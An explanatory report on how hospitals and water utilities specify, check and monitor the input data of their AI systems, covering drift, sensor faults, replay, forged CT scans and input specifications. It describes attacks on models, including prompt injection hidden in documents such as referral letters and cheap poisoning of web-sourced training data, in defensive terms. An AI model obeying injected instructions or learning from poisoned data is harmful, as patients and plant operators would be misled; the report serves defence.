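# Input-data controls and anomaly detection for AI in hospitals and critical infrastructure

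## How data reach an AI system in a hospital or a plant

Hospitals, power companies and water utilities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to turn data into alerts, predictions or recommendations. For example, one system flags brain scans that may show bleeding, and another recommends when a utility should run its pumps. A system's input data are the data it receives in use to produce an output, as distinct from the training data its developer used to make the model. If a scan carries the wrong patient's name, or a sensor reports that a half-empty tank is full, even a good model will not correct the error.

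An organisation uses input-data controls to specify which inputs a system may accept, protect them in transit and check them on arrival. Anomaly detection is the part of this work that finds individual inputs or groups of inputs that break the specified limits or are unusual, whatever the cause.

Several parties usually share responsibility for an AI system's input data. The operator is the hospital or infrastructure company that runs the system (the European Union's AI Act calls it the deployer), and the developer is the company that built it. Equipment vendors supply the scanners, sensors and controllers that produce the data, and a cloud provider may own the computers that run the model. The path of a single scan, and then of a single sensor reading, shows how these parties divide the work.

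### From the scanner to the radiologist's worklist

Suppose a large hospital sends 200 head scans a day to a model that looks for bleeding. For each scan, a doctor places an order in the electronic health record, the hospital's database of diagnoses, medicines and test results. The order goes to the radiology department as a message in HL7, a family of standards for exchanging clinical information between programs. FHIR, the newer HL7 standard, works over ordinary web connections. The computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray images of the head in thin slices and saves them in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. A DICOM file contains the image and a header of labelled fields, such as the patient's identity and age and the slice thickness. The scanner sends the files to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive from which radiologists open images.

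The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Heuron ICH, a program that flags suspected bleeding inside the skull, in May 2024. According to its description on the website of Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA clearance files, the image archive pushes each scan to the program. The program accepts the connection only if the archive is on its list of permitted senders, after checking the network address and credentials. A neural network analyses the scans in the order they arrive. If the result suggests bleeding, the program sends a notification with a small preview image by e-mail, text message or phone app. Some products also check the images before analysing them. In InferRead CT Stroke.AI, according to its file on Innolitics, a separate module compares each series of images with a list of requirements, and only a series that meets them goes on to the model.

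The result can also return to the hospital's own systems. Annalise Enterprise, which flags strokes caused by blocked vessels rather than bleeding, sends its finding to the archive or the department's ordering system, and the scan moves up the worklist from which radiologists take their next case. According to the March 2026 clearance file on Innolitics, the program never lowers a scan's priority, and radiologists continue to read scans as usual alongside it.

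That arrangement limits the harm a bad input can do. A scan that the model wrongly passes over keeps its usual place in the queue. For a bleeding detector from the company NeurocareAI, the clearance summary on Innolitics (2024) gives an average time to notification of 0.37 minutes, against 18.3 minutes under standard care. On those figures, a missed flag would delay notification by about 18 minutes, which is long for a patient who is bleeding but is not a missed diagnosis. The danger grows if staff start treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear, an interpretation that the clearance of Annalise Enterprise expressly rules out.

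The hospital, as operator, owns the scanner, chooses the scan settings and decides which images the archive forwards. The scanner's vendor maintains its software, and an update can change how the images look. The AI developer determines the model and therefore the kind of image it can handle. The images may also pass through other companies' systems. NeurocareAI's image analysis runs in Amazon's commercial cloud, while CuraRad-ICH, another bleeding detector, depends on a third company's worklist program to receive images and return findings, according to its file on Innolitics. InferRead CT Stroke.AI can instead run on a server inside the hospital.

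The slice thickness a hospital chooses for its scans, which the AI developer does not control, may affect the system's accuracy. Annalise Enterprise had an area under the curve of 0.952 on slices up to 1.5 mm thick and 0.933 on slices between 1.5 and 5 mm. On this common summary of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The margins of error overlap, so part of the difference may be luck.

### From the water tank to the pump settings

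Infrastructure companies depend on operational technology (OT), which is programmable equipment that senses or controls physical processes, such as the operation of pumps, valves and turbines. Suppose a water company fills a storage tank with electric pumps and wants to run them when electricity is cheap, without letting the tank run low.

A sensor measures the depth of the water and sends an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that converts the signal into metres and starts or stops the pumps by fixed rules. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many controllers and displays them to the control-room staff, who can send commands back. A historian, a database for time-stamped process readings, stores the values. The AI model takes recent levels, flows and past demand from the historian, forecasts how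 much water customers will use, and recommends which pumps to run and when. The control-room staff accept or reject the recommendation.

A reading passes through three systems before it reaches the model. The controller converts it using a formula. The supervisory system may repeat the last value it received when communication is interrupted, and many historians save space by storing only changes above a set size. A water level of 3.2 metres in the historian may therefore differ from the actual level.

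Engineers describe such installations with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's equipment and networks into levels, from the physical process up to the office. The levels and AI uses below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies. The middle column adds the water company's equipment.

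| Purdue level | In the water example | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pumps | Source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small predictive models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA system, control-room screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, pump model | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to staff |
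| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for planning and billing | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of combined plant and office data |

CISA notes that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and that large language models, which generate text, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. If the water company moved its pump model from level 3 to a cloud service, the same readings would leave the plant's network, and the cloud provider would control a step that the company now controls. Vendors are also increasingly building AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function. A company can therefore end up operating a model it didn't intend to buy.

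Staff at the hospital are better placed to notice a bad input than staff at the water company. A radiologist opens the same images that the model received and will probably see if they are blurred or show the wrong part of the body. Nobody at the water company examines every tank reading, and the control-room screen displays the same wrong figure that went into the model. The company can, however, check the tank's level against the water that has flowed in and out, since the two must agree within limits.

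### Safety and security

CISA always uses "safety" to mean physical safety, the avoidance of harm to people or property. Security means protecting information and systems from unauthorised access (confidentiality), unauthorised change (integrity) and loss of service (availability).

Safety and security can fail separately. A level sensor jammed by limescale can cause an overflow without any intruder on the network. Someone who copies the historian's records breaches security without causing an overflow, although the stolen data might help in planning a physical attack later. A person who alters the level reading to keep the pumps running threatens both safety and security. Ordinary security controls are of little use against the jammed sensor, because its readings arrive from the right device, over the right connection and in the right format. An operator that wants sound inputs therefore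 has to check the values as well as how they arrived.

### AI that monitors a plant, and checks on what goes into AI

In a plant, "anomaly detection" usually refers to AI that monitors the plant itself. For example, a model may search SCADA data for early signs that a pump bearing is wearing out. Checking an AI system's inputs is a different task because it looks for problems with the readings, not the pump. The water company needs these checks for its pump model even if it has no monitoring AI.

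An AI system that monitors a plant may also need input-data controls. If a vibration sensor works loose, a model that depends on it may report that a good pump is failing, or that a pump about to fail is sound. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for guidance on critical infrastructure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes plant monitoring among its examples of AI that needs protection. It calls for such systems to be hardened against adversarial input, meaning data crafted to mislead a model, and monitored for changes that take the plant outside the conditions for which testing has verified them.

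An operator can also check the AI's outputs. For a system that forecasts maintenance needs, CISA suggests a statistical test for outliers in the predicted downtime, along with a log of every input and output. An output check will catch an absurd recommendation but not a wrong input that leads to a plausible one.

### The vocabulary of detection

A quantity's distribution describes which values are common, which are rare and how widely they spread. The water level in the example tank may be between two and four metres on most days and hardly ever above four and a half. A detector typically reduces each input to a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that someone has to choose.

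Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A missed detection is a real problem that raises no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Moving the threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other. Innolitics reproduces results for Annalise Enterprise that show this. On thin slices, the program at its most sensitive setting found 89.2% of strokes and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the scans without one. At its strictest setting, it found 84.5% of strokes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the scans without one.

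The chance that an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that have the problem. In a test on 600 scans from three US hospitals, Heuron ICH found 86.3% of the bleeds and had a false alarm rate of 12.4%, according to the file on Innolitics. Hall (2025) reports similar performance for a newer product, Scaida BrainCT-ICH. If 10 of the example hospital's 200 daily scans show bleeding, a program with Heuron's figures would on average flag eight or nine of them and miss one or two. It would also flag about 24 of the 190 scans that show no bleeding. Roughly three in four alerts would therefore be false, even though the program classifies nearly nine in ten scans correctly, both with and without bleeding.

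That model is built to find bleeding, so a scan that shows bleeding is an ordinary input. When an operator checks the inputs themselves, the base rate is the share of inputs that are faulty or malicious, which may be far lower than the share of scans that show bleeding. If one of a day's 200 scans is faulty, a check with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about ten false alarms and at most one true one. CISA therefore tells operators to work out how many false positives to expect and to compare them with the base rate of true positives.

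### How widely hospitals and utilities use AI

A national survey found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The survey's definition includes billing and scheduling tools as well as clinical ones, and traditional statistical models as well as machine learning. Use was much more common among hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than among independent hospitals (37%). Among the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from the vendor of their record system, 52% had models from other companies, and 50% had built some of their own, making this last group both operators and developers.

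Some hospitals that use predictive AI don't monitor it. Chang and colleagues report that 79% of the hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. These figures cover evaluation in general, and the share of hospitals that check incoming data could well be lower. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common than predictive AI in the same year. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of US hospitals had it in their record systems.

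Departments that read scans are further along in using AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of radiology departments in the United Kingdom used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, and that 58% used it to pick out features on scans. Every department in the country provided answers. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of US neuroradiology departments in a national survey reported using AI, mainly for stroke. Respondents also had concerns about accuracy and false positives.

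Evidence on water utilities is more limited and suggests much lower use. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey of 49 randomly chosen large US utilities, found that 12 had used AI in some form, mostly as experiments or partial models. More recently, the equipment company Xylem estimated that about 15% of large water utilities worldwide use AI, according to a promotional article, Creamer Media's *Does water management need artificial intelligence?* This estimate deserves caution because Xylem sells to that market. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), which draws on a survey of 100 professionals, describes adoption in asset management as "almost nonexistent".

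Interest in AI exceeds its use. In a survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), 56% of respondents expected some positive impact from generative AI, and 49% said they had no policy on AI use.

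## How inputs go wrong: faults, drift and attacks

The cause of a bad input determines who can fix it. A technician can replace a failed level sensor, but only the developer can retrain a purchased model that no longer suits a hospital's patients, and the security team handles an intruder on the network. An alarm shows that an input is unusual but rarely identifies the cause, because very different causes can make inputs unusual in the same way.

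### Nine causes

| Cause | What changes | Who or what could cause it | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or transfer fault | A reading or record stops matching the thing it describes | Wear, dirt, a broken connection, a typing error | Gaps, frozen or impossible values, or a plausible wrong value |
| Changed equipment or protocol | The way staff or machines measure and record | A new scanner, laboratory test, software version or unit | A jump on a date that matches a work order |
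| Data drift | The distribution of inputs over time | Seasons, an ageing population, a merger | Shifting averages; accuracy may hold |
| Concept drift | The correct output for a given input | A new disease, treatment or definition | More disagreement between outputs and confirmed results |
| False data injection | Measurements, so that the system acts on a false picture of the process | An intruder or insider with access to sensors, controllers or the network | Plausible readings that may conflict with other instruments |
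| Replay | Old, genuine readings take the place of current ones | The same people | A normal-looking process that does not react to commands |
| Adversarial example | Small, deliberate details of one input | Anyone who can supply or alter the file | An ordinary-looking input and a wrong output |
| Prompt injection | Content that a language model reads now hides instructions | Anyone who can write what the model reads, such as the sender of a referral letter | An output or action that nobody requested |
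| Data poisoning | The data from which a model learns | A data supplier, an insider, an intruder | Normal inputs, and new errors after an update |

Data drift and concept drift are statistical patterns, while the other rows describe events. An event can cause drift. For example, a new scanner can change the images, which is data drift. An investigator who finds drift therefore still has to find its cause.

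Data drift is easier for an operator to measure than concept drift. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X, which the operator can estimate as soon as the inputs arrive. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each correct output Y given an input X. To estimate P(Y|X), the operator also needs the correct outputs, and a hospital may wait days for a laboratory to confirm an infection.

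The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a common source of names for deliberate attacks on machine learning. The final edition, published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). A new draft keeps that arrangement and concentrates on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. NIST announced the draft on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). The draft uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, in line with the Trump administration's usage (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

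Data poisoning targets a model's training, while adversarial examples and prompt injection target the finished model. The attacker's capability matters as much to an operator as the stage of attack. An outsider who can only send a letter to a hospital might attempt prompt injection, whereas false data injection at a water plant requires access to its equipment or network. The taxonomy deals with attacks, so it has no category for a jammed sensor or a change of season. The terms "false data injection" and "replay" come from control engineering, and both attacks can harm a plant that uses no AI.

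### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

An epidemic can change a hospital's patients and the meaning of their symptoms at the same time. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the record-system company Epic, uses health-record data to warn staff of patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned each hospital's data to the date of its first COVID-19 case.

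Three weeks before that date, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after it, the daily number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but the number who set off an alert had risen by 43% to 1,363 (21% of patients).

Part of the rise in the percentage is weak evidence about the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and, on average, sicker patients. If none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The 410 additional daily alerts came from patients whose data matched the model's pattern for sepsis. These counts are good evidence of data drift, but they can't establish concept drift because Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct.

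The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the alerts as spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have a fever and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. A virus then brings in another 100 patients with fever, none of whom has bacterial sepsis. Fever has become more common, which is data drift, and the share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis has fallen from 30% to 15%, which is concept drift.

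The chair of the hospital committee that made the decision co-wrote the letter, so this account comes from people close to the decision. The letter also gives no count of false alerts, so the claim of concept drift at Michigan rests on clinical judgement. That judgement is plausible, but an operator would have needed confirmed diagnoses for the patients who set off alerts to demonstrate it.

Drift over years can do harm that is much harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* includes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did in the training period. Nurses are unlikely to notice one extra missed case in 100 patients.

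### A new scanner, and a new blood test

When a hospital replaces a CT scanner, every image may change in sharpness or noise while radiologists still make the same diagnoses. A program that compares new scans with reference data, a stored sample on which the model was shown to work, may raise an alarm on the first day. The alarm correctly indicates that the images have changed, but it does not show whether the model can still detect bleeding in the scans.

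A diagnostic model may not work on images from a new scanner, even if the scans look fine to a person. Finlayson and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that turned out to rely on which scanner and which technician had produced the image, so it could fail after a change of scanner. To find out whether a model still works, the hospital has to compare its outputs on the new images with confirmed diagnoses.

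New equipment can also change what a value means. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A laboratory that buys a more sensitive test will detect smaller amounts, so "detectable troponin" becomes weaker evidence of a heart attack than under the old test. This is concept drift for a model that receives only "detected" or "not detected". Routine updates to the record system can have a similar effect when they change a field's definition but not its name.

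### A failing sensor and a patient intruder

Suppose the level sensor in the water company's storage tank drifts out of calibration over a month, and its readings become too high by one more centimetre each day. In a second scenario, the sensor is sound, but an intruder adds the same growing error to its readings on their way to the historian. The model receives the same numbers in both cases, so no statistical test on those numbers alone can distinguish the fault from the attack.

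Comparing the reading with inflow and outflow can show that it is wrong, but the company needs other evidence to find out why. An engineer can measure the depth by hand and follow the value from the sensor to the controller and the historian. If the sensor itself shows the wrong depth, the likely cause is poor calibration, although somebody may have tampered with the device. If the sensor is right and the historian is wrong, a conversion error or an intruder changed the value on the way. Configuration records and network logs may show which.

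An intruder who can also alter the flow readings can make them agree with the false level, so the comparison will not detect the error. The manual measurement would still reveal it. The company can also stop using the level reading as soon as it knows the reading is wrong, before anyone has established the cause.

### Forged tumours in CT scans

Some attacks change too few inputs to create a trend. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used an image-generating neural network to add lung tumours to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of the patients with a removed tumour to be healthy. On the 20 genuine scans, they made one wrong diagnosis in total.

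Mirsky and colleagues also tested the forgeries on a prize-winning AI model for lung cancer screening. They report that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan they had altered, but their detailed results indicate that it detected cancer in four of the 30 scans from which they had removed it.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours. Elsewhere, the paper puts the attack's success after the warning at 70% and 90%, which would fit an average that counts the AI model as a fourth reader. All these percentages are rough, because there were only five altered scans of each kind. Knowing about the attack helped somewhat with added tumours and hardly at all with removed ones. One radiologist did identify all ten cruder forgeries,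 in which the team had simply pasted a tumour into the scan, but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes.

The experiment had only three readers, and a radiologist at work may have a patient's earlier scans for comparison. It is still strong evidence against relying on human readers to catch altered images, and they are the main safeguard in the hospital arrangement described earlier. Later work, such as *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), compares methods for detecting such forgeries by computer.

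A forged tumour is closer to false data injection than to an adversarial example, although Mirsky and colleagues present it as an attack on machine learning. An adversarial example exploits a weakness in the model, and a person looking at the same image usually sees nothing wrong with its content. A model that finds cancer in a scan with a convincing forged tumour has interpreted the image correctly. A better model would make the same diagnosis, so the hospital has to protect the file or detect the alteration.

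### Stuxnet and replayed readings

The best-known case of replay is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by taking over the controllers that ran them. It also recorded readings from normal operation and played them back during the sabotage, so the plant appeared to be running as usual. The attack did not involve AI, but a model that took its inputs from the same source would have received the same false readings.

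Replayed readings can pass checks that would catch invented ones. Because they came from the plant itself, they have the right format and units, stay within the normal range and match the reference data. But they don't reflect later changes in the plant. If control-room staff slow a pump and the reported flow stays the same, either the pump has not responded to the command or the reading is not current.

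### When operating data return to training

A bad input usually spoils one output, but it can do lasting damage if the operator or developer later trains the model on it. Suppose the water company retrains its demand-forecasting model every month on the readings in its historian. An intruder who altered a month of flow readings would also change the model, and its forecasts might stay wrong after the readings returned to normal. A faulty flow meter can do the same. Staff who check only current inputs will find nothing wrong, so they also need to know which readings went into each update.

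Operators of language models depend on training data that they have never handled. In guidance on AI data security, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand warn about datasets that consist of links to web pages. Anyone who takes over an abandoned web address can change the content that the link leads to. The agencies estimate that gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. They also cite a 2023 analysis, which found that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their edits to the regular snapshots that developers download.

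These estimates describe how much data an attacker could reach, but not how much a medical model's answers would change. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* is a case study of clinical language models and breast cancer. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use machine-written text to corrupt the databases of medical facts that programs compile from research papers. Such experiments can show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out on a model that hospitals use.

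### Does the speed of a change reveal its cause?

In their May 2025 guidance, the agencies also say that, as a rule of thumb, a slow change in a system's performance is more likely to come from data drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want a quick, large effect. They cite no evidence for this view of attackers.

The rule is an unreliable way to tell drift from attack, because drift can be sudden and attacks can be gradual. It does have some basis. Populations age and equipment wears out gradually, as the sepsis model from 2008 to 2010 illustrates, and an attacker who wants a tank to overflow quickly has no reason to change its level reading slowly.

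Sudden changes often have innocent causes. The first cause of drift on the agencies' list is a data field that switches from miles to kilometres. A replacement scanner or a record-system update can also change inputs overnight. The sepsis alerts changed somewhat more slowly. The share of patients who set off an alert had held at 9% or 10% for two months. It was 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case, 11% a week later, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. Most monitoring staff would call that increase sudden, although no attacker was involved.

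The rule also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose the water company sees 20 sudden changes a year from maintenance, replaced sensors and software updates, and suffers one attack in ten years. Even if that attack is sudden, it is one of 201 sudden changes in the decade. A sudden change may be somewhat more likely than a slow one to be an attack, but it will still nearly always have an innocent cause.

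Attackers can choose how quickly they alter the data. The intruder who adds a centimetre a day produces the gradual change that the rule attributes to drift. One forged scan among a hospital's 200 a day would barely change any average, and replayed readings would look steadier than the real process. An operator that ran security checks only after abrupt changes would miss all three attacks.

Records of what else happened at the time are a better guide. When a change is sudden, staff can look first for a work order, software update or new supplier with the same date. If they find none, a security investigation is more justified. A slow change is a reason to check the instrument against an independent measurement, whatever cause staff suspect.

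### Confirmed attacks and demonstrations

A confirmed attack on AI through its inputs requires a real attacker and an AI system in everyday use. None of the cases above meets both conditions. Nobody attacked the AI system in Michigan, and the Natanz attack did not involve AI. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network, but they were carrying out a penetration test, a trial break-in to find weaknesses.

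The evidence on prompt injection in medicine also includes demonstrations. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, staged 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models, and their attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials. The experiment measured how often attacks succeed in a simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how often anyone attempts them.

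In 2019, a quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 image archives that were reachable from the internet. An intruder might have used any of them to alter scans, but the count is not evidence that this happened.

Reported incidents would probably understate the true number, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary scan and a hospital that discovers a wrong diagnosis has little reason to suspect the image file. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. They raised concerns that conventional security monitoring may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour, and that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. They also recommended common formats for reporting incidents.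 According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main incident response guide and examine what information organisations should share about incidents involving AI.

Operators can therefore estimate how often faults occur more reliably than how often attacks do. The water company can use its maintenance records to estimate how often its level sensors fail, and so roughly how many fault alarms should prove true. It has no comparable record of attacks on its pump model, and even if it knows of none, some may have gone unnoticed.

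## Describing the inputs a system is built for

An input specification is a written statement of the inputs a system may accept. It covers their source, format, units and ranges, and the population or operating conditions they come from. Without one, staff who notice an odd reading have no written limit to check it against. The specification also records the tested conditions that Sheh and Stanley call "verified regions of validity". An operator that the EU AI Act requires to use suitable input data would find it hard to show compliance without a specification.

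### The layers of a specification

A specification first lists which scanners, sensors and programs may supply data, by model and software version. It then gives the format, the units and, for readings over time, the sampling rate. If the developer trained the pump model on one reading a minute, but the historian stores a value only when the level moves by five centimetres, the model receives readings at irregular intervals, even though each value is correct. The specification should also define each field. In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA (2025) gives the example of a hospital and a manufacturer that both have a field called "sex". One may record sex at birth and the other what patients report about themselves.

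Permitted ranges and rates of change often follow from the equipment. Suppose the water company's tank is five metres deep and has a surface of 400 square metres. If the pumps can add at most 200 cubic metres an hour, the level cannot rise by more than half a metre an hour. If customers never draw more than 300 cubic metres an hour, it should not fall by more than 0.75 metres an hour.

A range check alone can miss a mistake in units. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into a benchmark table of 1,000 records and measured which checks responded. When they divided half the values in two numerical columns by 100, the range check did not respond because the smaller values were still within the permitted interval, but a check for values far from the median did. Similarly, a water level of 3.2 metres that arrives as 0.032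 would pass a limit of zero to five metres, but a rate-of-change check would catch the sudden drop.

Checking the relations between variables catches errors that leave each value plausible on its own. If 150 cubic metres flow into the tank in an hour and 110 flow out, the level should rise by ten centimetres. Jung and colleagues also replaced half the entries in each text column with other entries from the same column. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for matching the list of known values fell by only 0.004, while the score for whether the values in a record belong together fell by 0.887.

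The population or operating regime is the group or conditions the limits apply to, such as adult patients, or a water network in ordinary supply rather than during maintenance. The last layer is the permitted share of missing values, which often can't realistically be zero. Jung and colleagues used a synthetic set of 745,380 patient records to predict falls. Every record lacked at least one value, so a rule against incomplete records would have rejected all of them.

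A single overall limit on missing values can also hide a gap in one group. Suppose a hospital allows 5% of patients to lack a nursing assessment. If ten of 100 patients are over 85 and nurses have skipped only five patients, all from that group, the hospital meets its limit but the model lacks the assessment for half of the oldest patients. Some systems also record a missing reading as -999, and a program that treats this placeholder as a real measurement will feed it to the model.

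The developer has to supply the parts of the description that depend on how it built and tested the model: compatible devices, formats, units, definitions, the population, and how the model handles missing values. Because the developer cannot know local details such as the surface area of a particular tank, the operator has to measure what its own equipment and patients produce, including the usual ranges, the rates of change, the agreement between instruments, and the share of values that are normally missing.

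### Limits for a head scan and a water tank

The table gives a possible specification for the hospital's bleeding detector and three entries for the tank.

| Input | Limit | Check | Who supplies the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner model | On the list of tested models | Compare the manufacturer and model in the DICOM header with the list | Developer |
| Slice thickness | Up to 5 mm | Read the header, and calculate the spacing from the slice positions | Developer |
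| Contrast | None | Read the contrast field; if it is blank, look at the order and scan protocol | Developer |
| Patient age | 22 or over | Calculate it from the birth date, and compare that date with the health record | Developer |
| Body part | Head | Compare the header with the doctor's order | Developer |
| Missing header fields | None of the five above; others at their usual share | Count blanks and placeholders each day, by scanner | Developer names the essential fields; hospital measures the usual share |
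| Tank level | 0 to 5 m | Compare every reading with the limits | Water company |
| Rate of change | Rise up to 0.5 m an hour, fall up to 0.75 m | Compare each reading with earlier ones | Water company |
| Agreement with flows | Within 3 cm over an hour | Subtract outflow from inflow, divide by the surface area and compare with the change in level | Water company |

The contrast and age limits match those in the FDA (2025) clearance file for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which covers non-contrast scans of patients aged 22 and over. The slice-thickness limit matches the thickest slices in the test of Annalise Enterprise that Innolitics describes.

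Several of the checks use a second source because a header can be wrong or ambiguous. A technician who picks the wrong preset may label a neck scan as a head scan. An empty contrast field may mean that the patient received no contrast or that nobody filled in the field.

### Turning limits into measurements

A hospital or water company can use the ISO/IEC 5259 series, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, to report how well its data meet such limits. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines a data quality requirement as a property of the data together with acceptance criteria for a particular use. Part 2 applies to the data a system receives in operation as well as to training data, and it groups its measures under 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness,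 consistency, timeliness and representativeness. Part 1 covers terminology. BSI's *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning*, which covers the governance framework in the series, lists management requirements under Part 3 and processes under Part 4.

Most of the measures are ratios, X = A/B, where B is the number of items to which a requirement applies and A is the number that meet it. If the tank's sensor sends 1,440 readings in a day and 1,426 are within range, the score is 0.99. The score is the same whether the 14 out-of-range readings are scattered over the day or consecutive, though the difference matters a good deal to anyone controlling a pump.

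The standard does not specify what the range should be. Jung and colleagues report that organisations hardly use the measures, because the standards define what to count but not how to decide whether an item passes. They sorted the measures by what each one needs. Counting blanks requires only the data, while a range check also requires a limit from an expert or from clean reference data. Some measures are hard to automate because they require human judgement. These include representativeness, the measure a hospital would need to judge whether a model suits its patients.

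The team's software automates 20 measures, and on the fall-risk records several scores fell along with the model's accuracy. The area under the curve was 0.879 with no damaged values, 0.868 with 5% damaged, and 0.776 with 50% damaged. The researchers introduced the errors themselves and mixed blanks with wrong ages and miscoded diagnoses, so the result does not show how many blanks alone the model could tolerate. A developer could run the same kind of test with only missing values and put the answer in the specification.

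### What developers publish

Developers can record much of this in a model card, a short summary of how they trained and tested a model and when its use is appropriate. A data card does the same for a dataset, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* explains. The FDA's draft guidance, which has no legal force, suggests a model card. It also recommends that a device's labelling list compatible equipment and acceptable scanning protocols, describe known limitations, and explain what happens when inputs are lost and how users can make sure their data are suitable.

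Published documents often fall short of that list. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found full public information on intended use for 11 of 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. The documents for a prostate product omitted the magnetic field strength and scan sequences it needed, and those for a chest X-ray product did not specify whether it accepted front views, side views or both. For *How AI should be used in radiology*, researchers asked the vendors of 203 products in 2022 to submit or confirm their intended-use statements. The vendors of 46 products did not respond.

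Information about patients is even scarcer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that demographics of study participants were not reported for 95.5% of devices. Of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% had summaries that included race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan. None had complete demographics for its performance study, and 16 had only the number of cases.

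These studies counted what developers make public. Customers may receive more in the user manual, but a hospital comparing products to buy will mostly see the public version. The public file for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, for example, gives the shares of test scans by scanner manufacturer, but no scanner models, slice thicknesses or required header fields. Only about 29 of the 294 test scans (9.9%) came from Siemens equipment, too few to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy. A hospital with Siemens scanners would do well to ask for the missing details and more test results before it signs a contract.

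### Choosing reference data

Fixed limits do not describe what inputs within them usually look like. An operator needs reference data for that, and the statistical methods described later compare new inputs with this data.

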